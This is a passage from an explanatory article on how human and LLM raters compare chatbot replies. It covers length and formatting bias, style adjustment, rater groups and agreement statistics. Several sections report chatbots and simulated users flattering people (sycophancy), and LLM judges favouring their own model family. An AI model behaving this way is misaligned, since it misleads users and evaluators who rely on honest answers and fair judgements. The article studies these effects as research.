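after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. If the answers had been equally long, the best one would have won about 57% of the time. About two thirds of its original lead over 50% was therefore associated with length.

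Even this experiment doesn't isolate bias, because some of the added text may have been useful legal analysis that the lawyers would have been right to reward. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better answer 64% of the time when the lengths were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart, so they may have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was.

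A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and change only the layout, for example by removing bold type. Researchers can also deliberately add flaws to the answers, as Wu and Aji did in *Style Over Substance*, to see whether raters miss an error in a polished reply.

Researchers can also avoid large differences in length when they select the texts to compare. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) compares fact-checking articles by people with articles by a language model. The researchers kept only pairs in which the human article had 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs. In the subset that 99 participants judged, the human articles averaged 351 words and the model's 334. The researchers also shuffled the order of the two articles. Choosing pairs by length makes a statistical correction for length unnecessary,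 but the result applies only to claims on which people wrote about as much as the model, and the articles still differ in other ways, such as tone.

### The style-adjusted Bradley–Terry model

Public arenas can't choose matched pairs, because visitors write the prompts and the models decide how much to write. They use style adjustment instead, a statistical correction of the ratings for differences in length, formatting or wording. Arena's version comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

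ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The odds are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins, and ln is the natural logarithm. β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Multiplying them by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts them into the rating points used earlier. Without the other terms, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Each z measures how the two replies in one contest differ in one of four features, the number of tokens, headers, bold passages or lists. Each γ is the change in the log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation in that feature. Fitting the model to all the votes estimates the strengths and the γ values together. If every z is zero, only β_A − β_B remains, so the adjusted ratings predict which model would win if the two replies were alike in these four features.

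To calculate z, LMSYS first divides the difference between the replies by their sum:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/60, or 0.33, for replies of 40 and 20 tokens. For replies of 520 and 500 tokens, it gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, which reflects how little 20 extra tokens matter in a long reply. LMSYS then standardises the results so that the γ values for different features are comparable.

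Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its replies are typically longer by one standard deviation. The log-odds of A winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. LMSYS estimated γ for length at 0.249, and subtracting this leaves 0.156 for the difference in strength. The predicted win rate for replies of equal length is therefore 54%, and A's lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 27.

The values for lists, headers and bold text were much smaller, between 0.019 and 0.031. The adjustment still changed the leaderboard considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version the operators tried later, which also counts emoji and sorts replies into five levels of sentiment,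 from very negative to very positive. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany a better answer, which is the same difficulty as with length.

The γ values also vary between sets of votes. Huang and colleagues fitted the four-feature model separately to their two rounds of voting, held within weeks of each other. From the first round to the second, the value for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, and the value for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. Each change is about 1.7 standard errors, so both could be due to chance. About 1,000 votes are too few to estimate precisely how much to subtract for style.

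### 137,293 French votes

A much larger set of votes comes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. *What Wins a Vote?*, led by a researcher who works for the site, examines which features of a reply were associated with winning.

The researchers first reconstructed what each voter had seen. In 15,357 conversations, or 11%, the chat continued after the vote, and they excluded the later text because it couldn't have influenced the choice. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer. The researchers removed this reasoning wherever it was marked in the data, because otherwise a model could have appeared to write long answers when the voter saw only a few lines.

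They then measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. The simplest measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as an answer gets longer, because words such as "the" are repeated. They therefore calculated it within a moving window of 50 tokens and averaged the results, which gave a score almost unrelated to length.

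The table shows how a reply's odds of winning changed when it exceeded the other reply by one standard deviation in a feature. All figures are adjusted for which dialogue models wrote the replies. The last column comes from the joint model, which includes every feature and uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
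|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The figures for headers and lists shrink sharply from left to right because these features tend to occur together in long answers. When a feature is tested alone, its figure also includes the effects of the features that occur with it. In the joint model, the figure for lists was no longer statistically significant. The figures for bold text and vocabulary variety depended least on which other features the researchers included.

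An 11% increase in the odds raises the win rate in an even contest only from 50% to 52.6%, a gap of about 18 rating points. The odds go from 1:1 to 1.11:1, and 1.11/2.11 is 52.6%. On the same basis, length gives 52.0% and vocabulary variety 53.9%. The effects can add up, though. A reply that leads by two standard deviations in bold text would win about 55% of otherwise even contests.

The link between length and winning is modest on average, but much stronger among short answers than long ones. Among answers shorter than the median, a lead of one standard deviation in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. A few more sentences may complete an inadequate answer but add little to one that already covers the question. This fits the large gain DeepSeek's chatbot made when it stopped writing very short answers.

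Much of the apparent preference for bold text came from differences between models. The figure for bold was 11.0% when the researchers accounted for which model had written each reply, and 29.1% when they did not. Models that voters liked also tended to use more bold text, so the higher figure includes some of the effect of those models' other strengths.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the visitor voted after one message and 3.1% after several. The figure for vocabulary variety hardly changed. The researchers suggest that formatting helps voters most when they have little other information, and that over several turns they also see how well each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. This is plausible but untested. Visitors choose whether to continue, so the difference may instead arise because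 those who do have different questions or have already noticed a problem with an answer.

### Rankings before and after adjustment

The joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. In July 2026, the public leaderboard had its own adjustment that visitors could turn on or off, and it caused similar jumps. Turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

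This doesn't prove that the adjustment works, even though many people would expect GPT-5.3 to be near the top. For independent evidence, the researchers compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The table gives each ranking's rank correlation with each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Joint adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
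| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the joint adjustment lowered it with six. The differences are too uncertain to show that adjustment made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that it brought the ranking closer to measured ability. The comparison couldn't resolve the most striking cases, because neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 had a matching score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of the seven benchmarks.

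The formatting-adjusted ranking was slightly closer to Arena's rankings than the raw one was, but again the difference wasn't statistically clear. Arena's rankings are also based on votes, so being closer to them wouldn't show that the adjusted ranking measures ability.

### Does adjustment remove bias or quality?

Supporters of style adjustment say it measures something different from the raw vote. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes this as what people would prefer if every model had the same style. That estimate is useful to developers who plan to set the length and format of replies anyway. Adjustment also reduces the reward for padding. Companies that train their models to climb a raw leaderboard may make every answer longer and use more bold text, whether or not it helps the user.

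The main objection is that style can be part of what makes an answer good. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and headers help a reader find the relevant part of a long explanation. A model that explains each step of a proof will write more than one that gives only the result, so subtracting the effect of length takes away some of the credit for the explanation. LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced the method, and named step-by-step reasoning as something that could make an answer both longer and better.

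In the French votes, models that formatted more had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that formatting sways voters, or that better models organise their answers better. The models that formatted most also lost the most from adjustment, with a correlation of −0.98, but that only confirms that the calculation worked as intended.

In *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's reference model and the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra were level in both rounds after adjustment for style, but NVIDIA's model won 39 and lost 18 of 65 direct contests between them at the end of the second round. The direct result is more useful to a company that wants to know which model people prefer as it is. The adjusted rating is more useful for estimating which model people would prefer if both wrote in a similar style, but it depends on the adjustment equation being right.

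*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, with a clear statement of what the adjustment removes. A model that ranks fifth in both has a more secure position than one that ranks fifth in one and fortieth in the other. The operators should also choose the features to adjust for in advance. Otherwise they could cherry-pick again, by trying several adjustments and publishing the one that favours a particular model. Publishing both rankings seems the best option for now, but most visitors will probably look only at the one the site shows first.

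An arena could resolve part of the dispute by showing the same answer with its formatting to some voters and without it to others, chosen at random. If the answer won more often with formatting, the formatting itself must have caused the difference. Researchers would need about 2,900 independent votes to have an 80% chance of telling a true win rate of 52.6% from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of this kind, and *What Wins a Vote?* was still calling for them in September 2026.

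Such an experiment would show whether formatting changes how people vote, but not whether they are wrong to care about it. To learn that, researchers would also have to test whether the formatted answer helped people, for example by asking them to find a fact in it or follow its instructions.

### Position on the screen

Position is easier to study because software can assign it at random. On compar:IA, the model labelled A won 49.94% of the decisive votes. The 95% confidence interval is about 49.7% to 50.2%, so any overall advantage from position was tiny.

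Position bias can still appear when votes are collected in a different way. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into comparisons of two randomly chosen models. When Arena started counting these votes in May, it reported a bias towards the model on the left but didn't publish its size. Perhaps visitors who hadn't asked for a comparison were more likely to pick the first answer they read and move on.

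Random placement keeps a position bias from favouring one model, but the bias still blurs the result. Suppose 40% of voters always choose the left-hand reply, and the other 60% judge carefully and prefer model A 70% of the time. If A is always on the left, it wins

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%

of the votes. If it is always on the right, it wins 42%. With random placement it wins 62% on average, so the right model is ahead, but by less than the 70% among careful voters.

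Random placement can also be uneven in a small study. In 100 comparisons, A might appear on the left 60 times by chance. That would raise its expected win rate in the example above from 62% to 66%. Researchers can avoid this by placing each model on the left exactly half the time. They can also show every pair to different raters in both orders and check whether the preference reverses.

Arena instead corrected its ratings by adding a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model, similar to the terms for style. This correction is easier to defend than the one for style, since being on the left can't make an answer more complete. But it removes only the average advantage, so some bias may remain if position matters more for long answers or on small screens.

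Randomising the positions of replies does not reduce bias from length or formatting, because a reply has the same length and formatting in either position.

### Order and anchoring

The items a rater has already seen can also influence a judgement. An average reply may look good after five terrible ones, and a tired rater may read the last items less carefully than the first. Researchers can reduce these problems by showing each rater the items in a different random order, so that no model always comes last. Side-by-side comparison adds some protection because both replies in a pair follow the same earlier items. But tiredness still makes the votes noisier, even if it affects both models equally.

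The turns of a conversation can't be shuffled in this way. In its converted direct chats, Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Its replies may have fitted the conversation better, or the visitor may have chosen that company's model because they already liked its style. In the second case the vote reflects a real preference, but the effect would still favour companies whose models people often choose for direct chats. Arena added another term to its ratings to correct for this.

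Anchoring is a related effect in which people stay close to the first number or example they are given. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested it with 77 online workers, who rated the readability and coherence of replies from three early chatbots. The workers could enter any number as a rating. Only about half of them saw a standard reply with a score of 100 for both qualities.

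Workers who had seen the standard gave ratings closer to 100, and their ratings were generally more consistent with each other. The greater consistency doesn't show that the workers had become better judges. Suppose two workers would have rated a reply 60 and 140 without the standard. If seeing the standard moves both ratings halfway towards 100, they give 80 and 120. The gap between them has halved, although neither worker has noticed anything new about the reply.

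The anchor can also hide differences between chatbots. If one deserves 40 and another 60, the same pull moves them to 70 and 80, halving the gap. Randomizing the order doesn't help when every worker sees the same anchor. Researchers could leave the anchor out, or give different workers different standard scores and measure how much the ratings change.

The experiment can't show whether the number or the standard reply had more influence, because workers always saw them together. A good example may legitimately help raters understand what coherence means. Santhanam and colleagues also varied whether they asked about readability and coherence on one screen or two, which they call presentation order. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the order of the chatbots' replies affects the ratings.

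## Who does the rating

Two studies can use the same replies and layout and still find different winners, because their raters want different things and have different reasons for taking part. Researchers mostly use four kinds of rater: paid crowdworkers, trained experts, volunteers on public arenas, and a chatbot's intended users.

### Four kinds of rater

Crowdworkers are people who do small paid tasks online, and their votes reflect what such people think of a stranger's conversation, or of one they started only because a researcher asked them to. They often earn a fixed sum per task, which rewards speed. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, report paying crowdworkers $1.43 to compare two long conversations on eight qualities. At that rate, someone who reads for ten minutes earns $8.58 an hour, and someone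 who skims for three minutes earns $28.60.

Trained experts can check things that other raters can't, such as whether a drug dose is safe. Their votes reflect a professional standard, which may differ from what users want. A doctor might prefer a precise answer that a patient can't follow. Hourly pay gives experts less reason to hurry, but it makes each judgement expensive. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 15 trained annotators, paid an average of $25 an hour, for a test of LLM judges. They checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for each of five judgements on every pair of replies. Each pair took about 12 minutes and cost about $5, whereas a quick vote in Sedoc and Ungar's study cost about 1.2 cents.

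Visitors to a public arena are unpaid. They come out of curiosity or for free access to good models, so they gain nothing by rushing through many votes or by checking an answer before they vote. A few may want a particular company to win. Their votes measure the preferences of people who know about the site and like using it, and frequent visitors count for more. Jung and colleagues warn that a pooled ranking can reflect the values of the most active groups, especially on political questions.

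A chatbot's intended users have the best reason to care about the answer, because they need it. They also know what they were trying to do. But most have no reason to give a rating, and those who give one may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

### Employees and customers in the Alexa Prize

In 2017, during the first Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams, Amazon compared ratings from intended users with ratings from volunteers. When customers asked Alexa to chat, it connected them to one of 15 anonymous chatbots at random, and afterwards asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again. More than 1,000 Amazon employees volunteered to talk to the same chatbots, also assigned at random, and rated how coherent and engaging the conversation was.

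*Conversational AI* (2018) reports that customers and employees ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. If this is an ordinary rank correlation, a chatbot's position typically differed by one or two places between the rankings. A difference that small can still decide who reaches a final. Amazon picked two finalists on customers' ratings alone and a third partly on employees' ratings.

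The employees' average rating was 20% lower than the customers'. The employees may have been harsher judges, but they also answered a different question. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues report averages of 3.0 for all customers and 2.4 for a group that rated engagement, also a 20% gap, but they describe this group as recruited Alexa users and don't mention employees. They suspect that having to examine how engaging a conversation is makes people give lower scores. If so, the gap has little to do with working for Amazon.

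Experience with the chatbots may matter too. Customers who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice gave an average rating of 2.8. A team that tested its chatbot on one group and compared the score with another group's average could see an improvement or decline that wasn't there.

Customers in the competition could also skip the rating, and only some gave one (*Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, 2020). If annoyed customers tended to leave without rating, the average ratings were too high, probably most of all for the worst chatbots.

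### Crowdworkers, students and developers

The Alexa Prize used scores for single conversations. Finch and colleagues also tested side-by-side choices, using four groups of raters and four chatbots. The groups were 32 crowdworkers, 46 students who had chatted with the bots, eight students who only read the transcripts, and three chatbot developers who had not worked on any of the four bots. The researchers compared how large a difference each group found between each pair of chatbots.

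Likert ratings varied little between groups of raters. Excluding the developers, the groups' estimates of the difference between two chatbots rarely disagreed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Side-by-side choices varied more. The developers differed most from the other groups, often by more than 0.4 on the equivalent scale for votes, which is about the distance between win rates of 50% and 69%. They generally saw larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did.

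Finch and colleagues recommend Likert ratings because they found them more stable across groups. But they collected fewer side-by-side judgements, with only 72 comparisons from the developers, and they averaged the size of each disagreement regardless of its direction. Random errors can't cancel out in such an average, so a method with fewer judgements looks less stable even if the groups have the same preferences. Finch and colleagues also advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people think, which seems sensible even though three developers are too few to represent the profession.

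Raters were also hard to find for the study. Many students were willing to chat with the bots, but few wanted to read other people's conversations. The design of a task can influence who takes part.

### Recruiting by age, ethnicity and politics

HUMAINE recruits raters from known groups, so it can measure how much preferences differ between them. Petrova and colleagues paid 23,404 people in the US and UK £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They set up 22 overlapping groups based on country and on age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent both models the same messages (at least three), and picked a winner or called a tie on four qualities and overall.

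These participants talked about different things from Arena's visitors. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport at 8.8%. Only 2.4% were requests for technical help, whereas about 30% of the Arena prompts that Jung and colleagues analysed concerned programming. Changing the group of raters therefore usually changes the mix of prompts.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and Petrova and colleagues estimate a 95.6% probability that it really was the best-liked of the 28. Other models' positions depended more on who was judging. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth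 in the same age groups.

Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so noise should have affected age, politics and ethnicity about equally, and it probably doesn't explain why age had the largest figure. The age difference may arise because older and younger people like different answers to the same question, or because they asked about different things. Researchers could separate these two explanations by giving every age group the same prompts.

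The tie rates varied even more. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons for the overall winner but in 65% for trust, ethics and safety. Someone who chats about football is unlikely to find out whether a model is safe, so the 65% doesn't show that the models were equally trustworthy. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators, who used ordinary prompts, also called far more ties on safety (94.6%) than on overall quality (13.8%). Petrova and colleagues suggest testing safety with conversations designed to bring it up.

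The HUMAINE paper has three authors, all of whom work for Prolific, a company that supplies participants for research studies. Prolific benefits if AI developers decide that they need carefully balanced groups of raters. The authors have published their data, so other researchers can check how much the groups differ.

### Weighting to the census

HUMAINE collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of its groups, so that even small groups had enough votes to analyse. A simple average of all the votes would give small groups too much influence on the overall ranking. Petrova and colleagues corrected this with post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the census population.

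Suppose that people under 55 prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and people aged 55 and over prefer it 35% of the time, with no ties. On a website where 80% of the voters are under 55, A's win rate is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55%

In a population where 55% of adults are under 55, it is

0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 35% ≈ 49%

Model A wins on the website but loses in the population. It wins whenever people under 55 have more than 60% of the weight. The right weights depend on whom the ranking is for, so they can't be worked out from the votes. For example, a company that sells homework help should give more weight to young people, while a public pension service should give more to old people.

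As with prompts, weighting reduces precision, especially when a group is almost absent from the sample. If only 50 of 1,000 voters are 55 or over but the group should have 40% of the weight, each of their votes counts eight times and every other vote about 0.63 times. The result is about as precise as one from 280 equally weighted votes. Outsiders can't apply this correction to Arena's public data, which include the language and time of each vote but not the voter's identity.

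Census weights also can't make the raters within a group more typical of it. For example, a 70-year-old who has signed up for online studies is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age.

HUMAINE's calculation also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues tested this on the tie rates. The assumption held well for age and politics in the US, where the separate effects of the two traits accounted for 93% of the variation and particular combinations for only 7%. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, combinations accounted for about half of the variation, although some of these groups were very small. For example, only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK.

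### One ranking for groups that disagree

Even a correctly weighted average may reflect the preferences of few raters. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreement in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. They count two votes as cancelling out if the votes favour opposite models in the same pair, and report that 72% of decisive votes cancel (their abstract gives the figure as nearly two thirds). This is weak evidence that groups disagree, because 72% of votes would also cancel if every group gave the better model in each pair 64% of its votes.

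When they fitted separate ratings for each language or language family, the models were much further apart than in the global ranking. Grok-4 was in the global top five but came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some groups had little more than 50 votes, so their ratings of 52 models would spread out by chance alone. But random groups of votes showed less spread, which suggests that language matters.

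Individual voters also seem to differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), the personal rankings of 80 of 115 active Chatbot Arena users had a correlation below 0.50 with the overall ranking. Differences in taste could explain this, but so could too few votes per user. The correlations also changed considerably between Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings, so noise is probably part of the explanation.

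Groups can also differ in how strongly they prefer a model, and single votes hide this. Suppose that 70% of users slightly prefer model A and choose it 73% of the time, while the other 30% strongly prefer B and choose it 98% of the time. Model A gets about 52% of the votes. On the log-odds scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses, the first preference has a strength of about 1 and the second a strength of about 4, so the average is

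0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

which favours B. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines this problem and concludes that collecting one vote each from more people doesn't solve it. Researchers need repeated comparisons from the same user on the same task to learn how strong the preference is. Even then, they have to assume that a more consistent choice means a stronger preference.

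*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the share of users who prefer the same excluded model to every model in a leaderboard's top group. The limit is roughly proportional to one divided by the number of top places. Suppose 60% of users like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones. An ordinary ranking might fill all five top places with brief models, leaving 40% of users with a favourite outside the top five. If the limit were exactly one fifth, at least one detailed model would have to move into the top five.

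This seems a better guide for someone who wants a short list of models to try, but a company can't use it to choose a single model to offer everyone. It also requires several comparisons from each user, and more as the number of top places grows. By January 2024, Arena had collected fewer than three votes per user on average.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge compares two replies and picks one, as a human rater would. It costs little and can judge thousands of pairs in a day. But its choices come from its training and represent a group of people only to the extent that they match that group's votes, so researchers still need human votes to check it.

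LLM judges tend to share people's preference for longer replies and often have a stronger one. Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges with trained annotators on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer reply in 64.9% of comparisons, and the annotators chose it in 60.2%. For overall quality, the two groups chose the longer reply almost equally often when the replies were within 25% of each other in length. When one reply was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than the annotators did.

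Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, looked only at cases where a model judge disagreed with people about which answer to a question was better. If length influenced the judge and the people equally, the judge should have picked the longer answer in about half of these cases. GPT-4o picked it in 248 of 419, or 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 57%. Llama 4 picked it in 54%, a difference from half that could be due to chance. About 70% of the human preferences in the sample came from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so the comparison is mainly with people who vote on those sites.

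Model judges also have biases that people can't share. A judge favoured replies from its own model family by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of the twelve pairings that Mikhailov and colleagues tested. Many judges also favoured whichever reply came first. The smallest Qwen model chose the first reply in both orders 46% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same verdict in about 87% of cases when the order changed.

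A panel of several judges doesn't necessarily help, because judges make many of the same mistakes. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all agreed with each other and disagreed with the annotators. A majority vote among those five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. However, only one annotator labelled each pair before a colleague reviewed it, so other people may have sided with the judges on some of these comparisons.

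The problem persists with newer models in specialist fields. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and LLM judges compared answers to real clinical questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but ordered the others differently. The rank correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. A panel of models scored −0.07, which is almost no correlation.

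### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a particular person, and may hold the conversation as well as judge it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated users work by running the same experiment on people and on simulated versions of them. They recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in an earlier study of AI preferences. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot and ranked them. Two versions had extra training on preferences from the earlier study, one received a written description of the user, and one was a standard model.

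GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's background and stated values. In one condition, it read the person's own conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held new conversations before ranking them. Its average rankings correlated with people's average preferences at 0.99 and 0.98, respectively, though a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. In the first condition, it also reversed the order of people's top two models.

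The simulations were much worse at predicting what a particular person would choose. The table compares the simulations with people on three measures. For people, the first row shows how often the version they ranked first was the one they had scored highest in the same session.

| | People | GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | GPT-4o holding its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice matched the person's | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
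| Version in first position ranked best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Version in last position ranked best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

A simulated user that held its own conversations matched the person's top choice only slightly more often than the 25% expected from random guessing. If position made no difference, each position would also be chosen 25% of the time. People chose the last position slightly more often than that, and GPT-4o chose the first much more often, probably because it read the four conversations one after another. Random ordering largely kept this bias out of the overall ranking, but not out of individual judgements.

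People and simulated users shared other biases. Both favoured longer replies, to about the same degree, and both rewarded specific advice, clear opinions and sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. Simulated users who held their own conversations cared less than people did about whether the chatbot acted like a friend. Mikhailov and colleagues did find a gap on length, but mainly when one reply was at least twice as long as the other. Replies in PRISM-X were short, at around 300 characters for a first reply, which may explain the different results.

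Simulated users often chose general policy topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. On a scale from 1 to 10, an automatic grader gave people's messages an average of 7.3 for naturalness and GPT-4o's 2.3. GPT-4o also flattered the chatbots much more than people did, and the chatbots' replies to it were more sycophantic and more opinionated than their replies to people. A developer relying on these simulations would therefore be testing chatbot behaviour that real users might rarely see.

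GPT-4o with a written profile is a basic simulator. Kirk and colleagues point to newer methods that train models specifically to imitate users, which may match real people more closely. For now, simulated users seem useful for an early check on which of several versions people will prefer on average, if researchers randomise the order and confirm the result with the chatbot's intended users.

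## Agreement, repeatability and statistical certainty

Even raters from the same group often disagree about the same two replies. Whether this weakens a study depends on whether the study needs agreement, repeatability or stability. Agreement is how often different raters give the same judgement on the same item. Repeatability is how closely the results of a second run of the whole study match those of the first. Stability is how little a ranking changes when some of its votes are removed.

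A method can have agreement, repeatability or statistical certainty without having the other two. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had LLM judges compare pairs of replies that Arena visitors had already voted on, and ran 500 of the comparisons three times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every repeated pair, but its verdicts often differed from the visitors' votes.

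### Kappa

Two raters who choose between two replies at random will agree about half the time, so 60% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match by chance, given how often they chose each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two.

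In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. At least three experts judged each pair. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.428. If exactly three experts judged every pair, they were unanimous on about 57% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choices harder and probably lowered agreement.

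Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, list two common scales for interpreting agreement scores. A score of 0.428 is "moderate" on the first, which uses that label for 0.4 to 0.6, but under the second, data scoring below 0.67 should be discarded. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so the score is more useful for comparing similar tasks than for accepting or rejecting a study.

Agreement can be much lower when the quality being judged is personal. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three people gave their preferences on the same conversations. Each pair agreed 49% to 63% of the time, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. The two who agreed least also differed most in age and background, but three people are too few to show that background was the reason.

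Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of whether chatbots use what they know about a user's preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance would also give 99.5%, so kappa is 0. They had almost no opportunity to show whether they could agree on a bad item. A study should therefore report raw agreement and the share of each answer along with kappa.

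Many studies have reported no measure of agreement, repeatability or statistical certainty. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 in which people evaluated computer-generated text, and only 24 reported any measure of agreement.

### How raters can disagree and still find a winner

Suppose that on every prompt, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing model A, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree with probability

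0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

which is exactly what chance predicts for people who choose A 60% of the time, so kappa is 0. But over 1,000 prompts with one vote each, A would win by about 600 to 400, a margin far too large to be luck. The individual votes are noisy, and averaging removes most of the noise. This is how Lee, Lim and Sedoc could find statistically significant differences between chatbots with kappas of only 0.1 to 0.5.

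In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) also found that raters agreed more on how systems ranked over many documents than on single documents. The raters were professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. The study used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two translators ranked the systems. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that both translators put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On single documents, the average was 0.29 for translations into Chinese and 0.40 for translations into German. Over all the documents that two translators shared, it was 0.85 for Chinese and 0.69 for German. The translators into Chinese therefore agreed less than the translators into German on single documents, but more on the overall ranking.

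Amidei and colleagues argue that some disagreement is legitimate, because people understand and value language differently. They recommend reporting correlations as well as kappa. If one rater gives three chatbots 2, 3 and 4 and a stricter rater gives them 1, 2 and 3, the raters never agree on a score, but their scores are perfectly correlated. This difference in strictness matters mainly when raters give scores, not when they choose between two replies.

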